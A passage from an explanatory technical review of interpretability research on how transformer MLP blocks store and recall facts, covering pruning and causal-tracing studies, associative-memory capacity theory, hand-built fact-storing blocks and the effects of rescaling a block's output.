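A cruder approach is pruning, which means deleting weights, to see which abilities disappear first. Engineers routinely prune models to make them cheaper to run. *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models* (Jin, Clement and colleagues, 2023) used SparseGPT, which removes a chosen share of the weights in each layer and adjusts the rest so that the layer's outputs on a small sample of text change as little as possible.

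They first pruned all the layers of four models with 13 to 33 billion parameters and measured what share of the weights they could remove before average accuracy fell by 5% of its original value. The limit was 30% on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 50% when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. It was 70% on another set of questions, where the passage gave a made-up answer for the model to repeat. Pruning therefore harms a model's recall of facts stored in its weights much sooner than its ability to use information in the prompt.

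To find out which blocks matter for factual recall, Jin and colleagues also pruned LLaMA-13B by removing weights from only the MLP blocks or only the attention blocks. Removing 60% of the MLP weights lowered TriviaQA accuracy by 14% more than removing 60% of the attention weights. For comparison, they used a task that needs no knowledge of the world, in which the model had to work out the label for a set of four whole numbers from 32 labelled examples in the prompt. In that task, MLP and attention weights appeared equally important.

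MLP blocks have about twice as many weights as attention blocks in a model like this, so removing 60% of the MLP weights is a much bigger cut than removing 60% of the attention weights. Part of the gap on TriviaQA could reflect the number of weights lost. The comparison task makes this less likely, because the same unequal cuts did about equal harm there. It doesn't rule it out, though, because models can lose around 60% of all their weights before this kind of task suffers much, and a task that tolerates both cuts provides little evidence about which is worse. Jin and colleagues also ran the comparison on only one model.

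Pruning has an advantage over causal tracing because it changes the weights themselves and tests the model on ordinary questions. The result supports the claim that recall depends more on MLP weights than on attention weights, but it does not show that the lost facts were in any particular block. It also does not show that MLP blocks are dispensable for other purposes, since they matter as much as attention blocks in the labelling task.

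### Models in which attention does more

Most of this evidence comes from a few model families. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, compared 17 models, including GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and versions of DeepSeek-R1 built on LLaMA or Qwen. They used 100 factual prompts that the models completed correctly, and focused on the last token of the subject.

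Their first experiment repeated causal tracing. In most GPT and LLaMA models, restoring early MLP outputs had the largest effect. ("Early" here covers roughly the region that Meng and colleagues call the middle, since layer 17 of 48 is about a third of the way up.) In the Qwen models and the DeepSeek models built on them, restoring early attention outputs also had a large effect, and in the smaller of these models it was more pronounced than the MLP effect.

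Two follow-up tests then disagreed about Qwen. One is the severing test, in which the program restores a clean state but holds either the attention or the MLP outputs at their corrupted values. Choe and colleagues applied it to the layers where the effects were most concentrated, and measured how much of the benefit of the restored state disappeared:

| Model | Benefit lost with attention severed | Benefit lost with MLP severed |
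|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31% | 70% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 11% | 89% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 8% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0% | 84% |

Going by this table, MLP blocks are about as important in Qwen as in LLaMA, and attention hardly matters in either.

In the other test, a knockout, Choe and colleagues ran the model without noise but set the outputs of either attention or MLP blocks to zero at the subject's last token, in five consecutive layers at a time. They then counted how many of the model's 50 highest-ranked tokens matched words from Wikipedia passages about the subject, accepting near-synonyms such as "laptop" for "computer". In GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B, the share of matches fell sharply when they knocked out early MLP blocks. In the Qwen-based models, it also fell sharply when they knocked out early attention.

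Choe and colleagues trust the knockout test more. They argue that information can bypass a severed attention layer by other paths, but cannot bypass an MLP block, which works on one position. They may be right, but the two results are also compatible if early attention prepares the input for the MLP blocks. In the severing test, the model receives a clean state that already contains whatever attention had contributed up to that layer. Severing attention after that point has little effect, but the MLP blocks still have to process that state. In the knockout test, the model receives no clean state, so without early attention the MLP blocks get poor input and recall suffers.

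This preparation may consist of joining up the parts of a name, so that the vector at "Needle" also reflects "Space". Choe and colleagues tested something close to this with 100 prompts whose subjects were single tokens. Early attention still had a stronger effect in the Qwen-based models than in GPT-2 XL, so joining up names can't be the whole explanation. Attention can also transform the vector at its own position, and some associations may be in the attention weights themselves. Neither test can distinguish between these possibilities.

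The knockout has its own weaknesses. Zeroing five blocks in a row puts the model in a state that never occurred in training, so general damage may account for some of the drop in the score. The score also counts words related to the subject rather than correct answers, so a model could score well and still give the wrong city for the Space Needle.

Later work on Qwen suggests that attention shares a role in factual recall with MLP blocks rather than replacing them. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies causal tracing to four models, including Qwen and Dream, which was initialized from Qwen's weights and fills in masked words in any order. All four have an early site at the subject's last token where MLP blocks contribute most. In Qwen and Dream, early attention also contributes, but less. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) reports that early attention and early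 MLP blocks at the subject both matter in every language model tested.

*Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues, 2025) describes a smaller experiment on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The researchers disabled layers, attention heads and neurons that were more active in recall than in reasoning. Accuracy on recall fell by 15%, while reasoning was almost unaffected. There were only 30 recall questions, so the drop corresponds to four or five of them. Because the researchers disabled all these components together, the result doesn't show how much of the drop was due to MLP blocks.

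The division between model families also has exceptions. In LLaMA-3.2-3B the knockout pointed to early attention, and in GPT-2 Large causal tracing showed that early attention had a significant role. One of the DeepSeek models built on Qwen gave inconsistent results. Choe and colleagues checked whether the width of the MLP blocks, the number and type of attention heads, or the size of the vocabulary could explain the pattern, but none did. Anyone planning to change a particular model would have to test it. The largest model in the study has 14 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to the much larger models now in use.

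### How the answer adds up

These experiments mostly concern the subject's position, but MLP blocks also act at the end of the prompt, where the model chooses an answer. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) studied this stage in Pythia-2.8B with prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". They split the logits by component and compared each component's contribution to the right answer, to other facts about the subject (such as Rome) and to other answers of the right type (such as Spain).

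Some attention heads extract facts about the subject regardless of which fact the prompt is about. For example, a sports head promotes "basketball" for Michael Jordan even when the prompt is about his country. Other heads respond to the relation, so for the same prompt they promote many countries, whoever the subject is. A third group does some of both. The MLP blocks behave like the relation heads. Their combined outputs at the final token promoted many answers of the right type but did not favour the correct one. For prompts ending in "plays the sport of", they promoted much the same sports for every athlete.

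The correct answer gets the highest logit because it is the only one that both the MLP blocks and the attention heads boost. Suppose the MLP blocks add 2 to the logits of Italy, Spain and France, and an attention head reading from "Colosseum" adds 2 to those of Italy and Rome. Italy ends up with 4 and the others with 2. The MLP blocks alone would leave Italy tied with Spain and France, and the attention head alone would leave it tied with Rome.

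In this example, suppressing the MLP blocks at the final token would weaken the model's preference for countries over other words, so it would be more likely to answer "Rome". It would not become more likely to say Spain instead of Italy, because removing the same amount from both logits doesn't change the odds between them. The model would still have access to the fact, but would be worse at giving the kind of answer the prompt calls for. A benchmark that only counts right answers would record this as a failure of recall.

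These results are compatible with causal tracing. Chughtai and colleagues accept that MLP blocks in earlier layers add facts to the subject's vector, and their measurements cover only the direct effect of MLP blocks on the logits at the final token. An MLP block at "Colosseum" could supply the information about Italy that an attention head later copies, and the logit split would attribute all of it to the head. The study is also small. They wrote the dataset by hand, and they counted a fact as known if the right answer was among the model's top ten tokens. They found similar mechanisms in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and other Pythia models, but examined those only briefly.

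MLP blocks therefore matter greatly for recall in every model family that researchers have tested, though attention moves the facts to where the model uses them and, in Qwen at least, also plays an important part at the subject tokens. The same MLP weights also help the model choose between "this" and "these" and determine what type of answer a question needs, so a drop in accuracy after scaling down an MLP block doesn't alone show that the block held the answers.

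## How can one matrix hold many facts?

Changing a few neurons seldom changes an answer, which suggests that each fact is spread across many weights. An MLP block would then have to store thousands of facts in the same matrix and keep them distinct. The simplest scheme that does this is the linear associative memory, which Teuvo Kohonen described in 1972.

### Storing and recalling

Suppose that fact i links an input vector kᵢ, standing for "Space Needle", to an output vector vᵢ, standing for "Seattle". Each is a list of d numbers and has length 1. (In this section kᵢ and vᵢ belong to whole facts, as ROME's edit keys do, and not to single neurons.)

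To store one fact, multiply every number in vᵢ by every number in kᵢ and write the products in a d × d table. This table is called the outer product, vᵢkᵢᵀ. To store N facts, add up their tables:

W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + … = Σᵢ vᵢkᵢᵀ

To recall fact j, multiply W by kⱼ. Each table returns its own output vector, weighted by how well its key matches kⱼ:

Wkⱼ = Σᵢ (kᵢ · kⱼ) vᵢ = vⱼ + Σ (kᵢ · kⱼ) vᵢ over all the other facts

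The weight on vⱼ is 1, because a vector of length 1 has a dot product of 1 with itself. The rest is crosstalk, a mixture of the other facts' outputs. If two facts have keys (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the keys have a dot product of 0.6, so looking up the first fact returns v₁ + 0.6v₂. If the second key were (0, 1), there would be no crosstalk. But a space of d dimensions has only d directions at right angles to one another, so a memory with no crosstalk can hold at most d facts.

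### Why 4,000 facts fit in 1,000 dimensions

Random vectors in a high-dimensional space are almost at right angles. The dot product of two such vectors is typically around 1/√d, or about 0.03 for d = 1,000 (Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues, 2023, *Birth of a Transformer*). Crosstalk is the sum of N − 1 output vectors, each scaled by about 0.03 and pointing in an unrelated direction. The squared lengths of unrelated vectors add up, so the total has a length of about √(N/d). That is 0.32 for 100 facts and 2 for 4,000, which makes the crosstalk twice as long as the answer.

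The memory still works because a language model only has to score the right answer above the other candidates, which doesn't require an exact copy of vⱼ. A candidate's score is the dot product of its vector with the output. The crosstalk is spread over 1,000 dimensions, and only the part along a candidate's vector affects that candidate's score. This part is about √N/d, or 0.06 for 4,000 facts, while the right answer scores about 1.

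| Facts stored (d = 1,000) | Length of crosstalk | Crosstalk along one candidate | Highest score among wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.32 | 0.01 | About 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.03 | About 0.2 |
| 4,000 | 2 | 0.06 | About 0.3 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 0.32 | About 1.4 |

The last column uses the highest-scoring wrong answer and includes that answer's chance overlap with the right one. At 100,000 facts, some wrong answer usually scores higher than the right one.

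Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, proved that a matrix can store a number of facts roughly proportional to its number of weights, d², ignoring logarithmic factors. If the keys must all be at right angles to each other, the limit is only d, so storing more than d facts causes some crosstalk.

Their theorem assumes that every fact has a different answer, which is often false. Suppose the 4,000 facts are people's home countries and there are only ten countries. Each country's vector then appears in about 400 terms of the sum. The crosstalk for a wrong country is about √(400/1,000), or 0.63, instead of 0.06, so the memory would make many mistakes.

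Keys in a real model aren't random, either. If two keys typically overlapped by 0.3 instead of 0.03, the crosstalk along one candidate would be ten times as large, or about 0.6 for 4,000 facts. So the table shows what is possible under good conditions and doesn't estimate the crosstalk in any actual model.

### Every fact uses every weight

Each of the million entries in W is a sum of 4,000 small numbers, one from each fact, so no entry stores only the fact about the Space Needle. Changing one entry has a small effect on the recall of every fact whose key has a non-zero number in that column. ROME treats a block's output matrix as this kind of associative memory.

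Multiplying W by a constant α rescales everything in it together:

αWkⱼ = αvⱼ + α × crosstalk

With α = 0.5 and 4,000 facts, the right answer scores 0.5 and the crosstalk along a candidate is 0.03. The ratio is still about 16 to 1, so the matrix on its own ranks the answers as before. Any harm from scaling must come from combining the rescaled output with the rest of the residual stream.

If W is the output matrix of an MLP block, each column is the value vector of one neuron. Under this scheme, every value vector would be a blend of all 4,000 outputs, so we would expect it to look like noise. But annotators found concepts in real value vectors much more often than in random vectors, so real blocks probably lie somewhere between complete sharing and one neuron per fact.

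Some evidence suggests that training produces memories of this kind. Bietti and colleagues proved that when the input and output vectors are fixed, gradient descent (the standard training method) leads to a sum of outer products, with a different strength for each pair. They also trained small two-layer transformers on sequences built from the character statistics of Shakespeare. Individual matrices learned to recall the pairs the theory predicted, although two later drifted from the prediction. In a version with four attention heads per layer, one of the functions was spread over several heads, which made it harder to tell which weights stored what.

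### Suppressing weak matches

The nonlinear function in an MLP block can remove much of the crosstalk. Bietti and colleagues give a simple version with one neuron per fact:

output = Σᵢ vᵢ f(kᵢ · x − b)

Here f is ReLU and b is a threshold. With the same 4,000 random facts and b set to 0.1, the neuron for the right fact has a match of 1 and outputs 0.9. The other matches are typically around 0.03, so only about three of the 3,999 exceed the threshold, and only slightly. The length of the crosstalk falls from 2 to about 0.02.

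The nonlinearity also lets a block respond to combinations. When a linear memory receives the sum of two vectors, such as one for "Space Needle" and one for "located in", it can only return the sum of its outputs for each. A neuron with a suitable threshold can fire only when both are present, which is useful for facts that depend on both a subject and a relation.

However, using one neuron per fact takes more weights than necessary. Each neuron has 1,000 input weights and 1,000 output weights, so the block would need eight million weights to store facts that one matrix can hold with one million.

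### Facts per parameter

*MLPs are Hebbians* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a counting argument to find the minimum number of weights needed to store a set of facts. Picking one answer out of 4,000 takes about 12 bits of information, so 4,000 facts take about 48,000 bits. If each weight can hold one bit, the model needs at least 48,000 weights. In general, for F facts with F possible answers, the minimum grows in proportion to F log F. A block that gives every fact its own neuron uses far more weights than this.

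Nichani and colleagues showed that sharing neurons gets much closer to the minimum. An MLP with m hidden neurons can store roughly m × d facts, again ignoring logarithmic factors. In their construction, the input weights are random, and each neuron's value vector is a sum over all the facts. The neurons together approximate

output = Σᵢ (kᵢ · x)ᵖ vᵢ

where the power p suppresses weak matches. For example, squaring leaves a match of 1 unchanged but turns 0.03 into about 0.001. Every neuron takes part in every fact, so this block gets its efficiency from exactly the sharing that makes isolated changes difficult. *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings* (2026) reports that ordinary gradient training of a one-layer transformer can also reach a capacity of about m × d facts in some settings.

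The theory allows facts to be stored outside the MLP block. Nichani and colleagues also proved that a one-layer transformer can answer every question in their artificial recall task if it has enough attention weights or enough MLP weights. This fits the evidence that early attention contributes more to factual recall in some model families than in others.

To measure capacity in trained models, Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, used 100,000 random sequences of 100 binary digits. Such sequences have no pattern to learn, so a model can only predict them by memorising them. Capacity grew in proportion to the number of parameters, at about 0.5 to 1 bit per parameter. (This is a little generous, because they counted a sequence as fully memorised at 90% accuracy.)

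They also tested where a one-layer model stored the sequences. They trained it on one set, then on a second until it had forgotten the first. They then restored the old MLP weights but kept the new attention weights. Without further training, this hybrid recalled the first set at above the rate of chance. The MLP block must therefore have held at least some of the information about particular sequences, though random digits are very different from facts about the world.

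### Building a fact-storing block by hand

Another way to study storage is to calculate the weights of a block directly from a list of facts. Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, did this in December 2025 in four steps:

1. For each answer, find the output vector that beats all other candidates by the widest margin.
2. Multiply this vector by a random matrix to compress it into a short code. The number of entries in the code only has to grow with the logarithm of the number of answers.
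3. For each entry in the code, choose random weights for the gate branch. Then solve a system of linear equations for the up branch, so that every key produces exactly the right number.
4. Multiply the code by the same random matrix, transposed, to expand it into a full output vector.

If the answer vectors are well spread out, the number of weights needed is proportional to F log F, which matches the theoretical minimum up to a constant factor. The block needs more weights when the vectors bunch together. In tests on random vectors, this construction needed between 5 and 150 times fewer weights than the one by Nichani and colleagues. Blocks trained by gradient descent needed about 20 times fewer than this construction.

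In July 2026, Garcia and colleagues, a largely overlapping team, published a simpler recipe. It starts with two random matrices, A and G, and computes the hidden activations as

φ(x) = (Ax) ⊙ (Gx)

This is the gated block of current models without the SiLU function. Its output matrix is then B = Σᵢ vᵢφ(kᵢ)ᵀ, up to a constant. This is the associative memory from the start of this section, with each fact's original key kᵢ replaced by its hidden activations φ(kᵢ), which are the fact's edit key. Multiplying the two branches effectively squares the match between x and each kᵢ, so the block returns approximately Σᵢ (kᵢ · x)² vᵢ.

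The simple recipe also needs a number of weights proportional to F log F when keys and answers are random. An improved version, which fits the matrices to the facts by least squares, needed 6 to 10 times as many weights as a trained block. The title *MLPs are Hebbians* refers to Hebbian learning, the idea that neurons that are active together form stronger connections.

Garcia and colleagues go further and prove that any MLP block can be rewritten exactly as such a memory, after a correction for how its hidden activations vary together. This result is an identity, like the weighted sum of value vectors, and the proof works for almost any sufficiently varied set of inputs, so it is not evidence about real language models.

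Inside a transformer, attention passes the block a noisy version of the key, so the right answer must score higher than the others by a clear margin. Garcia and colleagues found that a block could answer every exact query correctly and still fail often inside a transformer if its margins were too small. Dugan and colleagues found that adjusting the vectors so that a block could hold more facts made it harder for the transformer to use the facts it held. By the same logic, a densely packed block should tolerate less disturbance from an edit, but neither paper tested that directly.

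### Changing facts by swapping the whole block

Both teams then tried to change the facts a transformer stores by replacing its entire MLP block. Dugan and colleagues trained a one-layer model with a fixed fact-storing block to complete sentences about books and their authors. They replaced this block with one that held an entirely new set of facts. Without further training, the model gave the new answers with over 99% accuracy, and its loss on the other words in the sentences rose by about 3%.

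Garcia and colleagues repeated the test with 16,384 books and assigned new authors to up to 10% of them. At 10%, the model gave the new author for 99.8% of the altered books and the old author for 99.9% of the rest. By comparison, AlphaEdit, the best of three methods that correct the existing weights, gave the new author for 48.2% of the altered books and kept the old author for 76.6% of the rest.

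The comparison is uneven because swapping requires a new block that stores the complete revised list, including the 14,746 unchanged facts, while AlphaEdit adjusts an existing block. Swapping avoids interference by storing everything again, which requires a complete list of what the block holds, and nobody has such a list for a block in a pretrained model. The main results also used blocks trained by gradient descent, not calculated ones. When Garcia and colleagues repeated their test with calculated blocks, which had to be twice as wide, the combined editing score stayed above 0.98 out of 1.

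A block can rank the right answer first and still produce an output that the rest of the model can't use well. In Garcia and colleagues' experiment, a block trained only to rank the right author first was 100% accurate by itself but only about 90% accurate inside the transformer. The researchers had to train it to reproduce each author's full vector instead.

### How close are these models to real ones?

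The swap works in a modified transformer. Dugan and colleagues removed the residual connections, so that information could not bypass the MLP block, and froze some of the attention weights. In a blog post, *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, they explain that the frozen weights keep attention from becoming a second store of facts. When Garcia and colleagues measured only whether a transformer could learn its training facts, and not whether it could use a swapped block, capacity was 2 to 8 times higher. They take this as a sign that attention was helping to store the facts.

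To simplify further, the book experiment used a single token for each title and each author, and a separate small component to learn the wording of the sentences, so the MLP block only had to store facts.

Garcia and colleagues ran one check with vectors from a pretrained model. They recorded 500,000 pairs of inputs and outputs from a middle MLP block of Qwen3-0.6B, a small open-weight model, and used samples of up to 16,384 pairs as keys and answers for their own blocks. The number of weights needed still grew in proportion to F log F. This makes it more plausible that realistic vectors allow efficient storage, but it doesn't show that Qwen's own weights store facts in this way.

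Garcia and colleagues write that their analysis applies to constructed blocks in a single-layer transformer. They don't know how attention and MLP blocks share storage across many layers, and their blog post *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* lists how pretrained language models store facts as an open question. In a pretrained model, one block's output feeds dozens of later blocks, and its weights also help with grammar and arithmetic. A replacement built from a list of facts would presumably lose all of that.

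## What does multiplying a whole MLP block by a constant do, in theory?

Scaling an MLP block, unlike replacing it, requires no list of what the block stores. Whoever does it chooses one number, α, and the block's output becomes

α Σᵢ mᵢvᵢ = Σᵢ (αmᵢ)vᵢ

Multiplying an MLP block by a constant changes how much it contributes compared with attention, the other MLP blocks and the token's starting vector. Every memory coefficient changes by the same factor, so scaling can't strengthen one memory relative to another, or the right answer relative to crosstalk.

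Scaling the block by α also scales the differences between the amounts it adds to different tokens' logits. Suppose the block adds 4 to London's logit and 3 to Paris's. Taken alone, these contributions favour London by odds of e¹, or about 2.7 to 1. At α = 2 the contributions are 8 and 6, and the odds are e², or about 7.4 to 1. In the notation of Geva and colleagues, scaling raises each entry's factor exp(e_w · mᵢvᵢ) to the power α. The block's ranking of the tokens stays the same for any positive α, but a large α makes the top-ranked token much more likely than the second.

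Velikanov, Chahed and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learnable Multipliers* that only the relative sizes of the contributions to the residual stream matter, because the model normalises the stream before every block and again at the end. Doubling one block's output therefore gives the same model as halving the starting vectors and the outputs of all the other blocks.

### A conflict between the prompt and the weights

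Suppose a prompt contains a document which says that the Space Needle has moved to Portland, and then asks where it is. Attention copies the answer from the document and adds 4.0 to Portland's logit. An MLP block adds 3.0 to the remembered answer, Seattle. If nothing else separates the two and the final normalisation's divisor stays fixed, Portland's lead is

4.0 − 3.0α

At α = 1, Portland's logit leads by 1.0, which makes Portland 2.7 times as likely as Seattle. At α = 1.5, the block adds 4.5 to Seattle's logit, so Seattle leads by 0.5 and is 1.6 times as likely as Portland. The two tie at α = 4/3. The prediction changes even though the block contains no new information about Seattle and the document is as clear as before.

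Sun and colleagues attribute some hallucinations, in which a model contradicts a correct document, partly to later MLP blocks adding too much parametric knowledge to the residual stream. Suppressing those blocks should then help. In the example, α = 0.5 widens Portland's lead to 2.5, or odds of 12 to 1. But the document in the example is false, so suppression makes the model more likely to repeat a false claim.

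### What normalisation changes

The Portland calculation holds the divisor fixed, but a running model computes it afresh for every vector, and α changes it.

Suppose the rest of the stream has length 4 and the MLP output has length 3 and is at right angles to it. If the MLP output is multiplied by α, the total has length √(16 + 9α²) by Pythagoras, which is 5 at α = 1. Normalising the total to length 1 shrinks the rest of the stream to 4/5 = 0.80 and the MLP output to 3/5 = 0.60. (The squares of these lengths add up to 1.) At α = 10 the total length is about 30.3, and the normalised lengths are 0.13 for the rest of the stream and 0.99 for the MLP output.

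Strong amplification works mainly by shrinking the share of everything else. The block's own share can't exceed 1, so multiplying the block by ten raises its share by only about two-thirds, while the share of the rest falls to a sixth of what it was.

If the logits in the Portland example come from a stream with these lengths, the odds change as follows:

| α | Share of the rest | Share of the block | Odds, divisor fixed | Odds, divisor recomputed |
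|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | Portland, 55 to 1 | Portland, 148 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.35 | Portland, 12 to 1 | Portland, 19 to 1 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 | Portland, 2.7 to 1 | Portland, 2.7 to 1 |
| 1.5 | 0.66 | 0.75 | Seattle, 1.6 to 1 | Seattle, 1.5 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.83 | Seattle, 7.4 to 1 | Seattle, 4.0 to 1 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.99 | Seattle, 200 billion to 1 | Seattle, 73 to 1 |

The fixed divisor is a good approximation near α = 1 and a terrible one at α = 10. It also understates what happens when someone removes the block. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give a formula for the correction:

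change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × old logit + (S/S′) × change in the component's direct contribution

S and S′ are the divisors before and after the intervention. Removing the block in the example shortens the stream from 5 to 4, so S/S′ is 1.25. Portland's logit rises from 4.0 to 5.0, although attention adds the same amount as before.

Rushing and Nanda looked for this effect when they switched off single attention heads. In the small model Pythia-160M, they took the 2% of tokens on which one head contributed most to the right answer. Setting that head's output to zero shrank the divisor on all of these tokens. They estimate that the change in divisor accounts for possibly 30% of the compensation that follows the loss of a head. That figure may not hold for MLP blocks, but the formula applies to any component.

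Real MLP outputs are not at right angles to the stream, either. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured lengths and angles in the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B on ten school maths problems. The size of the blocks' contributions relative to the stream was fairly steady in the first half of the network, dropped sharply around the middle and grew again in the last few layers. After the earliest layers, contributions in the first half mostly pointed partly against the stream, while those in the second half pointed partly along it. Csordás and colleagues interpret pointing against the stream as erasing features and pointing along it as strengthening them. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) uses the same interpretation to compare models.

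The angle can reverse the effect of removing a block. With the same lengths of 4 and 3 but a cosine of −0.5, removing the block lengthens the stream from 3.6 to 4, so every other contribution shrinks after normalisation.

### How often the preference can flip

For the last MLP block, the divisor affects the size of a token's lead but not which token is ahead. Suppose the model uses RMSNorm and adds no bias after the division. The lead of token A over token B is then

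(a + αb) / S(α)

where a is A's lead from the rest of the stream, b is its lead from the block, and S(α) is the divisor, which is always positive. The sign depends only on a + αb. This is a straight line in α, so it crosses zero at most once. As α grows from zero, the model's preference between two tokens can flip at most once, and only if the block and the rest disagree. In the Portland example it flips at 4/3 whether or not one recomputes the divisor.

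LayerNorm can break this rule because its learned offset adds a constant to the lead after the division. The quotient can rise and then fall as α grows, so the sum of the quotient and the constant can cross zero twice.

With more than two candidates, the top token can change several times as α increases, even under RMSNorm. Suppose the word "the" gets −3 from the rest of the stream and 4.5 from the block. Portland is the top token up to α = 1.33, Seattle from 1.33 to 2, and "the" above 2. Someone who scales the block up to get the remembered answer can overshoot and get a common word instead.

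Seattle's probability therefore rises and then falls. With the divisor fixed, the slope of its log-probability is

(block's score for Seattle) − (block's average score over all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities)

Increasing α shifts probability towards the tokens that the block scores highest, which raises the average score. Once the average passes Seattle's score, Seattle's probability starts to fall. The same holds for every token, so each token's probability has at most one peak, and only the tokens with the block's highest score keep gaining probability however large α gets.

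Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, proved a result of this kind for steering, which means adding a fixed vector to the residual stream while the model runs. Their proof uses an idealised model without normalisation, but they observed the same rise and fall in real language models. Scaling a block is closely related to steering, since

αm = m + (α − 1)m

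where m is the block's output. It amounts to steering with the block's own output at strength α − 1, except that this vector is different for every token.

They also worked out that as steering in a normal transformer gets ever stronger, the prediction in the limit depends only on the steering vector and no longer on the prompt. This is because later blocks normalise their inputs, so their responses stay bounded while the added vector keeps growing. By the same argument, if an MLP block is amplified extremely, the model's prediction depends only on that block's output. That output still varies with the prompt, but it is probably a poor basis for a prediction by itself, because few of the tokens that whole blocks promote fit a concept.

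### Later blocks receive a different input

The single-flip rule applies only to the last MLP block. Scaling an earlier block changes the input to every later block, so those blocks may retrieve different memories.

In the toy block, the third neuron has key vector (−1, 1) and stayed at zero for the input (2, 1). If an earlier block supplied the input's second number, multiplying that block's output by α turns the input into (2, α), and the third neuron's match becomes α − 2. The neuron switches on when α exceeds 2, even if the input is normalised, because normalising changes the size of the match but not its sign. It then adds a value vector that was absent before, so the toy block's output is no longer a rescaled version of the old one.

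How much this matters depends on where the block is. Csordás and colleagues skipped one layer of Llama 3.1 70B at a time and measured how much the contributions of all later layers changed. Skipping a layer in the first half had a strong effect on later layers, and skipping one in the second half had a much weaker one. Layers in the second half also had almost no influence on the model's computations at later tokens. The simple sum should then be a better guide for scaling late blocks than early ones. (They skipped whole layers, attention included, and looked for the largest change on any token, so the measurements don't isolate the MLP blocks.)

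Later layers can also counteract the intervention. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) compared two measures in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using factual prompts that the model completed correctly. The direct effect is how much a block itself adds to the logit of the model's top token. The total effect is how much that logit changes when researchers replace the block's output with its output on another prompt. The total effect was smaller than the direct effect in most cases, whereas it would have been larger if later layers had merely broken down without their usual input. The two effects were only weakly correlated except in late layers. In one example, replacing the output of the attention block in layer 18 made the attention block in layer 20 contribute more.

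Rushing and Nanda found similar compensation for single attention heads in several model families, but the amount varied greatly between tokens. On some tokens it was close to zero. On others it exceeded the head's lost contribution, so the right answer's logit rose after they disabled a head that had supported it. If later layers respond to rescaled MLP blocks in the same way, a calculation like the Portland one could be wrong in either direction for any given prompt.

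### Everything else the block does

Multiplying an MLP block by a constant scales everything the block does, including the entries for grammar and arithmetic and the boost to all answers of one type. Some of this work lowers tokens' scores. McGrath and colleagues found that late MLP blocks in the Chinchilla model tend to lower the score of the token the model currently ranks first. When they disabled an attention block that had been raising this token's score, the MLP blocks lowered it less.

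Suppose attention gives Seattle a lead of 6 over every other city and a late MLP block reduces that lead by 2. The final lead is 4 at α = 1, 2 at α = 2, and 6 with the block removed (α = 0). Scaling this block up lowers the model's confidence in a correct answer, and scaling it down raises that confidence, which is the opposite of what one would expect from a store of facts.

Erasing is even more sensitive to scale. If an earlier block writes 2 units along some direction and a later MLP block writes −2 to clear them, the two cancel exactly only when the later block is scaled by α = 1. At α = 0.5, one unit of the old signal stays in the stream. At α = 1.5, the result is −1, a signal that the two blocks would not normally leave there.

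### Which weights to multiply

Multiplying the output matrix by α has the same effect as multiplying the block's output by α, unless the block has an output bias. Ye and colleagues write the block with such a bias, added after the weighted sum, so scaling only the matrix leaves the bias at full size. At α = 0, the block still adds this same vector to every token.

Whether scaling the input weights has the same effect as scaling the output depends on the nonlinear function. With ReLU it does, because ReLU(αz) = αReLU(z) for positive α, so multiplying all the key vectors (and any input bias) by α also scales the output by α. GPT-2 uses GELU, a smooth function without this property. Doubling the input weights raises the activation for a match of 1 from 0.84 to 1.95, a factor of 2.3. The activation for a match of 3 grows by a factor of only about 2.0, and the activation for a match of −1 shrinks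 from −0.16 to −0.05. This changes how much each memory contributes relative to the others, which doesn't happen when one scales the output.

In a SwiGLU block, the up branch enters the product linearly, so multiplying W_up by α multiplies the block's output by exactly α. Scaling W_gate doesn't have this effect because SiLU is nonlinear. If W_gate doubles, SiLU's output rises from 0.73 to 1.76 for an original match of 1 but only moves from −0.27 to −0.24 for an original match of −1.

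| Weights multiplied by α | ReLU block | GELU block | SwiGLU block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output matrix | Same as scaling the output | Same | Same |
| Input matrix (W_up in SwiGLU) | Same | Different blend of memories | Same |
| Gate matrix | None | None | Different blend of memories |

The table assumes that α is positive, that any biases are suitably treated, and that the block's output goes straight into the residual stream. Some models, including Gemma 2, normalise the output first, so multiplying the output matrix by a positive constant has no effect. In these models, α has to come after the normalisation.

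Two of these rescalings can also cancel. Multiplying W_up by 10 and the output matrix by 0.1 leaves a SwiGLU block's output unchanged, as does rescaling the input and output matrices of a ReLU block in the same way. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (Kim, 2026) lists these pairs and similar ones in attention, but excludes GELU blocks because the cancellation fails there. The length of a value vector therefore doesn't show how strongly its neuron writes to the residual stream, since the input weights can offset a change in that length.

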